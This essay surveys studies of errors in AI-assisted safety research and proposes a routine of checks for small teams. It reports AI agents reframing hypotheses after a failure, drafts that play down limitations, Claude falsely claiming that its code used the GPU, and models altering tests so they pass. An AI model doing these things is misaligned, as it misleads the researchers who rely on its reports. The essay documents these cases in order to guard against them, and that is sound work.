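Neither Dietz nor faul_sname submitted their work to a conference. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI safety paper that did go through review. Trehan and Chopra built a system of six agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation and Claude Code for experiments and writing. It attempted four machine-learning projects. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper on detecting jailbreaks.

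The idea was to send a model the same prompt several times and measure how much the replies differ in meaning. The system grouped similar replies and calculated their semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share of replies in a group × log of that share)

Five refusals form one group and give an entropy of zero. Two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive reply give about 1.05, using natural logarithms. The agents expected jailbreak prompts to produce mixed replies and therefore high entropy.

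The method failed in the first experiment because well-trained models refused jailbreaks in nearly the same words each time. One of the agents then changed the project's aim from showing that the method works to explaining why it doesn't. It replaced the five original hypotheses with seven new ones, the first of which was that the method does worse than simpler ones. Changing direction after a failure is normal, and the paper's abstract still states the original idea. But the new hypotheses were written after the result, and someone who saw only the second list could easily mistake them for predictions.

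The run also contained errors like those described earlier. The code at first ignored a separate context field in some of the test prompts. The evaluating agent did not flag degenerate outputs or statistically insignificant results until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra traced such failures to agents that read summary files, written during the experiment, instead of the raw logs. People also had to correct the first drafts, which played down the limitations.

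The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. It passed review by three AI reviewers and one human, as well as a check of its code. One AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses, while the others objected mainly to its narrow scope. The reviewers saw a version that people had already repaired, so its acceptance doesn't show that the agents could have produced a sound paper alone.

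However, a reader could easily have got that impression from the conference's form on AI involvement, which lists providing access tokens as the only human role in running and analysing the experiments. But in Trehan and Chopra's later account, people had to find and deal with the degenerate outputs. Like Dietz's introduction, the form left out the human corrections and made the agents look more reliable than they were.

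### A joke that readers took seriously

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles above a certain complexity. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus listed as first author. Lawsen (2025) argued that the fault lay mainly in Apple's tests. Some puzzles required answers that might be longer than the models could write, and some river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

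After the reply went viral, Lawsen explained that it was a joke filled with errors, as The Decoder reported. The trade news site RCR Wireless had presented it as a response from Anthropic and had to correct its story. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed to several mathematical errors in the reply and complained that people were still sharing it as a genuine rebuttal. Marcus had publicly defended Apple's paper, so he had more reason than most readers to look for errors in the reply.

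Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen on why so few people saw the joke. Lawsen wrote of realising "I'd messed up" on hearing from a researcher in the field that conference submissions of about this quality were common.

The reply also correctly identified some of Apple's puzzles as impossible to solve. Lawsen removed Claude's name from a later version because arXiv doesn't allow AI authors. That version's contribution statement credits Lawsen with noticing the key mistake in the river-crossing puzzles. A reader who confirmed that mistake might well have trusted the reply's faulty mathematics too.

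## What software checks, AI reviewers and human reviewers catch

A reviewer can only catch errors that show up in the material under review. A program that scans code has no access to the researchers' plan. An AI reviewer with the whole project folder can run the code and compare it with the plan. A person who reads only the finished paper can do neither, but may know the subject well enough to doubt the result. The table shows roughly what each is likely to notice.

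| Error | Software check | AI reviewer with plan, code and logs | Person reading the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls counted as refusals | If someone wrote a check for it | Often | No |
| New system prompt never reaches the model | If someone wrote a test for it | Often | No |
| Data leakage | Common forms, with many false alarms | Often | Only if the paper describes the split |
| Best of many runs reported as one | If it counts the runs | Often, from the logs | No |
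| Summary claims a check that nobody made | Rarely | Sometimes, from the logs | No |
| Fabricated reference | Yes | Yes, with a search | Yes, with a search |
| Conclusion goes beyond the result | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

### Software that scans code for known mistakes

Samsonau's scicode-lint, the tool that found the unused random seed in the vocoder, searches Python files for 66 kinds of mistake. Claude wrote a yes-or-no question for each kind, with at least three examples of code that contains the mistake and three of code that doesn't. When a researcher scans a file, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answers all 66 questions about it. Because the stronger model is needed only once, to prepare the questions and examples, the scan can run on a single graphics card and takes one to two and a half minutes per file.

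The question about leakage is whether the code calculates a mean or similar statistic from data that include the test set. Exceptions include statistics loaded from a settings file and code with a comment saying the choice is intentional. The second exception avoids some false alarms, but an AI assistant can write such a comment next to a real mistake, which the tool might then ignore.

Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real mistakes it finds.

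| Test material | Who judged the warnings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data-analysis notebooks, leakage through preprocessing | People | 65% | 100% |
| The same notebooks, repeated use of one test set | People | 80% | 18% |
| 50 short programs with 148 planted mistakes | Claude | 58% | 85% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to refine the questions | Claude | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from 35 other papers | Claude | 54% | Not measured |

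The tool found none of the leaks in which training and test data overlap. The refusal classifier described earlier has a similar leak, since replies to the same prompt end up in both sets.

Precision was lowest for the most serious warnings. In the first set of papers, only 5 of 21 warnings rated critical (24%) were valid, so a researcher would have to investigate about four to find one real problem. Many of the other valid warnings concern problems such as slow loops, which don't change a result. So 24 of 32 papers had at least one valid warning, but that doesn't mean three-quarters of them reached a wrong conclusion.

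Samsonau refined the questions over three rounds, which raised precision on the first set of papers from 20% to 62%. False alarms fell from 408 to 45, but valid warnings also fell, from 116 to 85. A researcher who would have ignored a tool with 408 false alarms is better off with the refined version, even though it misses more than a quarter of the problems the first version found.

### Tests that repeat the author's misunderstanding

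scicode-lint answered correctly on 97.7% of the examples that Claude wrote along with the questions. That figure is accuracy, while the 54% and 62% for published code are precision, so they aren't directly comparable. Samsonau also attributes the gap to the difference between prepared examples and real programs. If Claude didn't think of some form of a mistake when writing the question, it probably didn't write an example of that form either.

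The same thing happens when an assistant writes both the code for an experiment and its tests. Suppose the assistant in the refusal example assumes that an empty reply means the model refused:

```python
def refused(reply):
    return not complies(reply)

def test_empty_reply():
    assert refused("")     # no help given, so the model refused
```

The test passes, and a coverage report would show that the tests run every line of `refused`. But the function and the test are based on the same wrong assumption, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. If a person later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass may undo the correction.

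Asking the assistant for more tests doesn't solve this, because it will derive them from the same reading of the plan. A useful test needs expected answers from another source. For example, a team member could label ten replies, including an empty one and a partial refusal, before seeing how the code treats them. Someone who wrote a vague plan may still mislabel an ambiguous reply, but the team will see where the labels and the code disagree.

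### Stopping an analysis when an assumption fails

Other checks examine the data while an analysis runs. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that does this for AI agents. The agent works using eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query, and must declare each query's inputs. RADAR records what each operation returns, including column names and row counts. Before running the next query, RADAR compares it with these records and rejects it if they conflict.

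Suppose the agent filters a table for the country "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Ordinary software would run the query and return no rows, and a later step might report a total of zero. RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the values that do occur. It does this only if it has already listed every distinct value in the column, because a value missing from a preview might appear further down.

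Another check catches tables combined without a rule for matching their rows. In one benchmark task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR combined every row of one with every row of the other, producing a neat but meaningless 25-row table. RADAR blocked this step before it ran and prompted the agent for a matching rule, so the agent paired the rows by rank. In the refusal experiment, the same mistake would turn 300 replies under each prompt into 90,000 pairs.

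RADAR blocks suspicious queries only in the clearer cases. A filter that returns no rows can be correct, for example, so when the case is less clear, RADAR runs the query with a warning and the agent decides what to do.

Yan and colleagues used 1,054 data-analysis tasks to compare RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plan and code. They counted an answer as a silent error if it looked normal but scored zero.

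| | DS-STAR | RADAR with its checks off | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 377 | 289 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | – | 28.1% |
| Tasks with no answer | 84 | – | 24 |

RADAR had 289 silent errors and DS-STAR had 405, but the runtime checks account for only part of that difference, because RADAR also searches and reads files differently. With only the checks turned off, RADAR had 377 silent errors, so the checks reduced them by 23%.

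Most of the improvement over DS-STAR was in data transformation errors, such as bad joins, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Scope or selection errors, such as using the wrong group of records, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has multiplied the number of rows, but the data don't show that the researcher wanted to include only harmful requests.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and stronger models may make fewer errors to begin with. But the audit covered only answers that scored zero, so it undercounts wrong answers. Even with all its checks, RADAR delivered a completely wrong answer more than a quarter of the time without warning the user.

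### AI reviewers that run the code

An AI reviewer can look for mistakes that nobody listed in advance. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, tested this on 72 statistical projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. The projects modeled hidden processes, such as an epidemic in which the data include only reported cases, not all infections. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the course instructor had checked and combined their reviews.

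In April and May 2026, four versions of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same projects. Each could read all the files, run the code and raise up to 15 points per project. One version had no special instructions. The other three had a 13-item checklist on sound methods for this type of model. Of these three, one also had notes from the course, another could also write new instructions for itself as it worked, and the last also followed a procedure for challenging its own findings.

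The agents found only 32% to 36% of the problems that the human reviews had raised. But the agent without special instructions also reported six or seven major problems per project that the human reviews did not mention. Lee and colleagues investigated several of these by hand and confirmed serious bugs:

- A program treated the number of people currently infected as if it were the number of new cases. All four agents found this. The student reviewers had noticed that the model fitted badly but not why.
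- A program calculated how many people lost their immunity from the number infected instead of the number recovered. All four agents found this too, though one of them proposed an incorrect repair for a related bug.
- A project compared a disease model with and without immigration. The code defined the new version but never rebuilt the model, so both sets of results almost certainly came from the version without immigration.

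The third bug is the same kind of error as loading a new system prompt and never sending it to the model. The program still runs, but the comparison measures nothing. Only the agent without special instructions found the bug.

The checklist seems to have made the other agents pay less attention to such bugs and to whether the code did what the report described. They were better at finding the problems the checklist covered. For example, one of them objected in about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021 that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one. The agent without the checklist never raised this objection. The checklist did not significantly change how many of the human reviewers' points the agents found.

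The evidence for this shift is only suggestive, because the immigration bug is a single case and Lee and colleagues identified the broader pattern by asking another AI model to summarise the most common themes in each agent's findings. Still, a team that gives its AI reviewer a detailed list of statistical errors cannot assume that the reviewer will also look for other kinds of error.

People raised 271 problems that none of the four agents caught. More than half were about the interpretation of results or the argument, such as a conclusion that contradicted the test before it. Another 22% were about figures and presentation, including time axes that ran backwards. The agents could check whether the code calculated a curve correctly, but they did not judge what a flat curve meant for the scientific question.

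The human reviewers were students, and Lee and colleagues note that human reviewers typically don't run the code. An expert with a day to spend on the review would probably have found more of the bugs. The course also required code that reproduced the report, which made the agents' task easier than it would be with a typical research repository.

Access to the code matters a great deal. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, an AI reviewer given only the paper did no better than chance. AI reviewers can still raise valid points about a finished paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised were correct. The rest were wrong, so someone still has to check each point before acting on it.

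Authors and reviewers had mixed views of the AI reviews that the AI conference AAAI tried for its 2026 meeting, according to a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Of those who responded, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

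### Blind spots that writer and reviewer share

A second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a model can recognise two-thirds of the errors in a project and finds 90% of those. It then catches 60% of all errors. Three reviewers that each caught 60% independently would together miss 0.4³, or about 6%. Three copies of this model would miss about 33%, because none of them can recognise the remaining third.

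The problem is worse when the same model also wrote the code. Suppose its first draft contains 100 errors, and it finds and fixes 60 before handing the code over. About 33 of the remaining 40 are of a kind it can't recognise, so a fresh copy of the model will find only 6 of the 40, or 15%. A different reviewer that also catches 60% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the model's, would find 24.

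A fresh copy of a model may notice something that the first copy missed after a long session, but AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than human reviewers' do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms.

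These figures are indirect evidence. Reviewers can agree because they all find the same real problem, and agreement on the problems they report doesn't show that they overlook the same ones. The figures also don't show whether a model misses its own errors more often than another model's. To measure that, researchers could plant errors that are equally hard to find in code by two models and have each model review both models' code.

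In Dietz's experiment, only one of eight graders, all copies of the same model, flagged the data problem. Using a model from a different company should reduce the overlap in what the models miss, but it is unclear by how much, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same public code and may have learned the same bad practices from it.

### 288 researchers with and without ChatGPT

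The best experiment on human reviewers comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team received a published article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose two further tests of the conclusions. The organisers already knew of some errors in the code but had not made them public.

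The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tool. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the code and data themselves.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
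| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Teams that ran at least one good further test | 94% | 94% | 57% |

Major errors are those that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in the main variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of them as AI-assisted teams. The difference is barely significant in the raw data (p = 0.049) but clearer after adjusting for factors such as the event and the team's experience (p = 0.006). The adjusted result would remain barely significant after a standard correction for the study's seven main outcomes. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

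The AI-led results are badly out of date. The events took place between February and November 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Teams had to upload files to a chat window, and the model often lost track of long documents. Current agents work directly with the files, and those that Kohler and colleagues tested could rebuild most of an analysis without seeing the original code. Brodeur and colleagues called the 37% a likely lower bound on what AI could do.

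The result for AI-assisted teams may be less out of date. These teams could do everything the human-only teams could do, so ChatGPT's weakness alone doesn't explain why they found fewer major errors. They may have spent time on its suggestions that they would otherwise have spent reading the code. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have left part of the responsibility to the AI. In later interviews, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the data show no significant gain in speed. A stronger model would give better suggestions, but could also make people more willing to stop looking for errors themselves.

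People were not very good at finding errors either. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. The study's estimates imply that the human-only teams missed about 78%, even though each had up to three researchers, seven hours, the full code and instructions to look for errors. Peer reviewers usually have none of these advantages.

The experiment tested whether people could find errors in other people's code, so it doesn't show whether AI-written code is easier or harder to review. AI-written code may be easier because it is often tidy and well commented, or harder because its mistakes look more plausible.

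### Twice the output and no more reverted changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that ordered them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

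The number of reviewers did not keep up, so human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results also suggest that some of the lost human review had been catching few problems, or that the AI reviewers made up for its loss.

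He and colleagues warn that both measures can miss defects. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, so the revert rate is roughly the defect rate multiplied by the chance of noticing. If 10% of changes are defective and people notice half of the defects, the team reverts 5% of changes. The team still reverts 5% if the defect rate rises to 15% and people notice only a third. The developers may also have used the AI label mostly for safer changes.

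Errors are probably much less likely to be noticed in research code than in commercial software. A research team often runs a script once, copies the number into a paper and moves on. The first sign of an error may be that another group can't reproduce the result.

The study shows that a company with users, monitoring and automated tests can double its output without a visible loss of quality. It provides little evidence about a research group whose only safeguard is a colleague reading the code. That group would lose its main chance of finding errors if the colleague began to approve changes without comment.

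### When people can't judge the work reliably

Each error described so far had a right answer that a careful person could recognise once someone pointed it out. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research lacks answers that can be recognised this way. They are concerned about a future in which agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and they consider what would happen if those agents were wrong without sabotaging the work.

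The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The difficult ones are those for which "human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a model's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test.

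If people misjudge agents' work, they will approve some wrong results, and training on their approval will teach agents to produce more results like these. The training makes errors that people recognise rarer but doesn't remove the ones they overlook. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on a trained model is stronger.

They give other reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot. Agents can make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model under test. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

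Combining many results is also risky if they rely on the same assumption, even when each is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same training may share many such assumptions, some of which could be hard to identify.

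In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an error might go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released.

Their paper presents an argument and doesn't measure whether errors in AI-written research are already harder to find than those in human research. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and some of their reasons apply mainly to systems much more capable than today's. But an agent could make the file name mistake now, and a reviewer who checked only the code and statistics could easily miss it.

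Chen and colleagues replied in their study of automated alignment researchers that some alignment work avoids the problem. A program can check whether a training method reduces deception on a fixed benchmark. In one version of their text, they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They are more careful in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), where they base the decision on "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". That paper also contrasts its ten problems with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

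The reply is convincing on the narrower claim that benchmarks can replace human judgment of whether a particular method worked on a particular test. A method that was only good at persuading reviewers would not have raised scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the leading methods raised them for all ten problems.

Software checks can't replace judgment about whether a test measures the right thing. People still choose the benchmarks, and an AI model grades the answers for some of them, so the grader may share a blind spot with the AI whose work is being checked. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise, so they used three to five for each problem. Deciding how many benchmarks are enough, and what a good score implies about a model in actual use, is the kind of fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

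Even the small refusal experiment contains both kinds of question. One is whether the new prompt raises the refusal rate on 300 fixed requests. This has a definite answer, and a person who distrusts the assistant's code can recount the replies. The other is whether a higher refusal rate makes the model safer, which depends on which requests the team chose, how many harmless ones the model now also refuses, and what users will ask next. An assistant could write a persuasive answer to this second question, and the team might have no reliable way to tell whether it was right.

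## A review routine for a team of one to five people

Unlike a software company, an independent safety researcher often has no second engineer to read each change and no users to complain when something breaks. The researcher may not know anyone who understands the method well enough to question a result. An agent can also write more code overnight than one person can read in a week.

Most advice for such teams is based on experience, not trials. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) based *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* on their own use of AI tools. Their rules are for software that people will use more than once, whereas many safety experiments run on one-off scripts. UC Santa Barbara describes a similar list by 22 researchers, developers and data analysts in environmental science. Its senior author, Cat Fong, said earlier advice hardly accounted for "small teams,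 wildly different levels of coding experience in the same room".

A team without a second expert gets the most from checks whose results it can read without understanding the code. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, Russell Poldrack, who co-wrote the ten rules, describes asking Claude Code to rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run faster on a Mac's graphics processor. Claude claimed that the new version used the processor, but quick testing showed that it didn't and that it was much slower than the original. Poldrack is not an expert on graphics processors, but he didn't need to be one to see that the claim was false. He then spent several more hours on the problem before Claude concluded that the algorithm couldn't run on that hardware.

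### Eight checks in order of value for effort

The table ranks eight checks for an experiment the size of the refusal example, which had 600 short replies. The ranking and the times are rough judgments.

| Check | Time | Catches | Misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count rows and stop if any are missing | 20 minutes | Failed calls, lost rows | Complete data that are wrong | Tested on data-analysis agents |
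| Read 50 random replies | 1 hour | Scorer errors, broken inputs | Rare flaws, flaws the reader overlooks | A probability calculation |
| Write the analysis plan before the results | 45 minutes | Analyses chosen to suit the result | A bad plan | Tested in simulated trials |
| Run known-answer tests | 1 hour | Code that doesn't follow the plan | Problems that only real replies cause | Practitioners' advice |
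| Log every run | 15 minutes | The best of many runs reported as one | Runs outside the logging script | Tested with an AI reviewer |
| Recompute the main result from raw data | 1 hour | Stale files, wrong columns, wrong tests | Mistakes that both calculations share | Indirect evidence |
| Open every reference | 1 to 2 hours | Fabricated references, misattributed claims | Important papers nobody cited | Tested for existence only |
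| Publish code, transcripts and AI use | 2 hours | Whatever outsiders find | Everything, if nobody looks | Practitioners' advice |

All eight steps take about a working day. A team with less time should start at the top of the list, but it can't write the plan or start the log after the work is done. No one seems to have tested a complete routine like this one, so it isn't known how many wrong results it would prevent.

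### Missing rows and failed calls

It is fine for a script to keep collecting replies after one call fails. The analysis, however, should refuse to start until the data are complete:

```python
counts = results.groupby("prompt_version").agg(
    rows=("reply", "size"),
    empty=("reply", lambda r: (r.fillna("").str.strip() == "").sum()),
    unscored=("refused", lambda s: s.isna().sum()))
print(counts)

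if (len(counts) != 2 or (counts["rows"] != 300).any()
        or counts[["empty", "unscored"]].to_numpy().any()):
    raise SystemExit("Incomplete data, no result calculated")
```

The number 300 should come from the plan. An assistant might take it from the length of the results file, and then the check would always pass. Printing the number of rows after every join and filter is also worthwhile.

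Checks of this type reduced silent errors in the RADAR experiment, but they can't detect that 300 complete replies all came from the wrong prompt. An agent may also remove a check that its code fails. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often change tests to make them pass, and recommend committing working code (saving a version of it) before an agent makes changes. The team can then see exactly what the agent changed and undo it.

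### How many transcripts to read

Reading transcripts is the best way to find a problem that nobody thought to test for. If a share q of the transcripts contains a flaw, the chance that n random ones include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share with the flaw | Transcripts read | Chance of including the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 3 | 97% |
| 5% | 50 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 39% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |

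Three random transcripts would therefore very probably have included at least one with the problem that affected 68% of runs in Dietz's experiment. For a rarer flaw, present in a fraction q of transcripts, a 95% chance of including at least one example requires about 3/q transcripts, or 60 if the flaw is in 5% of them.

A reader can miss a flaw even when it appears in the transcripts they read. If a share q of transcripts contain the flaw and the reader recognises it in a share d of those, their chance of finding it after reading n transcripts is at most about 1 − (1 − qd)^n. For a flaw in 5% of transcripts, a reader who checks 50 has about a 92% chance of finding it if they always recognise it, but at most about 39% if they recognise it one time in five. The chance could be lower, because a reader who doesn't know that something is wrong will often miss it every time.

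A program should draw the sample of replies, because an assistant asked for "some examples" may pick tidy ones. The reader should grade each reply with the scorer's grades hidden, then compare. If the scorer disagrees with the reader on 5 of 50 replies, its error rate is probably between 3% and 22%, which is enough to justify grading more. Sorting all the replies by length and reading the ten shortest and ten longest takes another few minutes and finds empty or cut-off replies that a random sample could miss.

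Reading fifty short replies takes about an hour, but reading a single transcript of an agent's work can take 15 minutes or more. If a flaw affects 5% of all transcripts and a team can read only ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten contains the flaw.

### A plan written before the results

The plan can fit on one page. For the refusal experiment, it should state:

- the question and the two prompts under comparison
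- the number of requests and of replies to each
- what counts as a refusal, including partial refusals
- what happens to failed calls
- the main measure and the statistical test
- the smallest difference that would matter

The team then commits the page to the project's repository, which dates it. Later changes are allowed, but the paper should list them.

The evidence for this check is fairly good. In the simulated employment trials, agents that chose their own analysis reported far more false positives than a fixed analysis would have. But a plan can't help if it addresses the wrong question. Although Dietz's experiment had a clear design, it lacked the condition needed to test the idea in isolation.

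If the plan is detailed enough, the team can also check the code against it. In Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor rejected any description that left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the run, such as how the agent had built the training data. A small team can do something similar by giving the plan to a fresh AI session and asking what it would have to guess to write the code. The team should then decide each of those points itself, such as whether an empty reply counts as a refusal.

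### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs the analysis on data built so that the correct result is known in advance. It needs at least two versions, one with a planted effect and one with none. The simplest way to make them is to replace the model with a few lines of code and leave the rest of the program unchanged:

```python
def fake_model(system_prompt, request_number):
    refusals = 240 if system_prompt == NEW_PROMPT else 210
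    if request_number < refusals:
        return "I can't help with that."
    return "Sure, here is how."
```

The program should report refusal rates of 70% (210 of 300 requests) under the old prompt and 80% (240 of 300) under the new one. If it reports 70% for both, the new prompt never reached the model. For the version without an effect, the team changes the 240 refusals to 210, and the program should report a difference of zero.

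A person should choose these numbers and change them once to see whether the output changes too. If someone changes 240 to 255 and the program still reports 80%, the result doesn't come from the data. Bridgeford and colleagues warn of "paper tests", which an agent satisfies with made-up input values or dummy functions while the real code is broken. They also suggest asking the assistant to write a new test for each bug the team finds, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed.

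The team can also check the statistics by simulating 200 experiments with random replies and no true difference, then counting how many come out significant at the 5% level. If the analysis is correct, about ten should. In the earlier example of 20 replies to each of 50 prompts, an analysis that wrongly treated all 1,000 rows as independent would find a significant difference in about 110. The simulation must give replies to the same prompt the same tendency to refuse, or it won't reveal this error.

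Testing with a planted effect is especially important when an experiment finds no effect. Before a team reports that a model showed no deception, it should add ten deceptive replies written by a person to the data and check how many the scorer detects.

These tests can't show how the scorer handles real replies, because the fake model uses only two sentences. Support for the tests comes mainly from practitioners' advice, but their logic is hard to dispute, since a program that can't recover a planted effect shouldn't be trusted to find one in real data.

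### A log and a second calculation

Each time the experiment runs, its program should append the date, code version, settings, number of rows and main result to a log file. If the agent writes the log instead, it can leave out runs or describe them wrongly. The log lets the team report in its paper how many versions it tried. Chen and colleagues' system posted every result together with a copy of the code that produced it. Logs also help reviewers, as they did in Luo and colleagues' test.

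For the second calculation, the team gives a fresh session the raw replies and the plan, but not the old code or result, and asks it to calculate the main number. The session should start from the raw data because an intermediate file can be out of date. While revising a paper for a journal, one economist discovered that leftover code from an old data-cleaning file had affected the main result. The corrected result was no longer significant, and the economist never resubmitted the paper.

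A new session may still have access to earlier work. Chen and colleagues' agents began every round in a new session but read a memory file listing what they had tried and how it had scored. Memory files should be turned off for a second calculation, since they might contain the first answer.

If the two numbers differ, either could be wrong, or the plan could be ambiguous. If they agree, both sessions may still have made the same mistake, especially if they used the same model. For a simple refusal rate, a person can avoid that risk by counting the grades in a spreadsheet, which takes about ten minutes.

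### References

After the last edit, someone on the team should open every reference, check that the title and authors match the citation, and find the passage that supports the sentence citing it, even if a program has already searched for invented papers. At three minutes each, 30 references take an hour and a half. If the design depends on a paper, for example because it recommends a scoring method, a team member should read the relevant section in full.

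### Publishing the work and saying who did it

Outsiders can check much more if they have the code and the transcripts. An Apple team withdrew a conference submission after another researcher found a bug that nobody could have seen from the paper. The code gave the model the file paths of images instead of the images.

A safety team can publish its grades and harmless transcripts and share the rest only with researchers who ask. Some transcripts may contain harmful instructions, and test questions posted openly can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test.

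Researchers should also state in the paper what the AI did and what a person checked. Readers learn almost nothing from "We used Claude". They learn more from the acknowledgements of the ten rules, which describe how two authors wrote ten rules each, Claude helped reduce the 20 to ten, and the team then wrote and revised the text. Bridgeford and colleagues expect future standards to cover the systems used, the prompting approach and how the authors validated the code. They also insist that disclosing AI use doesn't reduce the authors' responsibility, including for wrong results.

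The most useful sentence in such a statement may be the one about what nobody checked, because it shows readers where to look for errors, though it is awkward to write. There is little evidence on whether these statements improve the work itself. They might, if researchers read the code to avoid having to admit that they hadn't.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose the two researchers in the refusal example follow the whole routine. They spend 45 minutes writing a plan to send each of 300 harmful requests to the model once under each prompt, count partial refusals as compliance, and compare the two prompts with a paired test. They commit the plan, and then Claude Code writes the program with a row check and a log.

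The known-answer test should report 70% and 80% but reports 70% twice, because the program loads the new prompt but never sends it. After Claude fixes this, both versions of the test pass, and the researchers ask for a test that fails if the two prompts sent to the model are identical.

They then run the experiment. The analysis stops because 18 replies under the new prompt are empty. The calls had timed out, so the researchers repeat them at a slower rate until they have all 600 replies.

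Before anyone calculates a refusal rate, one researcher grades 25 random replies from each condition with the scorer's grades hidden. The scorer has marked three of the new-prompt replies as compliance, although they refuse with the phrase "I won't assist with this", which isn't on its list. The researchers replace the phrase list with a model that grades each reply, record the change to the plan, and grade 50 new replies to test the model. The model's grades match theirs on all 50, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

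The new scorer counts 210 refusals (70%) under the old prompt and 234 (78%) under the new one. The phrase list missed 30 of the refusals under the new prompt, so it would have counted 204 (68%) and made the better prompt look slightly worse than the old one. Those 30 were 10% of the new-prompt replies, so a random sample of 25 replies had a 93% chance of including at least one of them.

Recomputing the results from the raw replies in a fresh session gives the same two rates but a z-score of 3.8 instead of 2.2. The original code used a test for two separate groups, although the plan called for a paired test. Of the 300 requests, 32 changed from compliance to refusal and 8 changed the other way, so z = (32 − 8) / √40 ≈ 3.8. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 4 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 15 under the wrong test.

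The log shows that the researchers had tried three versions of the new prompt on 40 other requests before choosing one. Because they chose it on different requests, the final result has no selection effect from that choice, and they mention the trials in the paper. Of the 22 references, one doesn't exist and another says nothing about the claim it is cited for. They delete both and publish the code, the grades and this statement:

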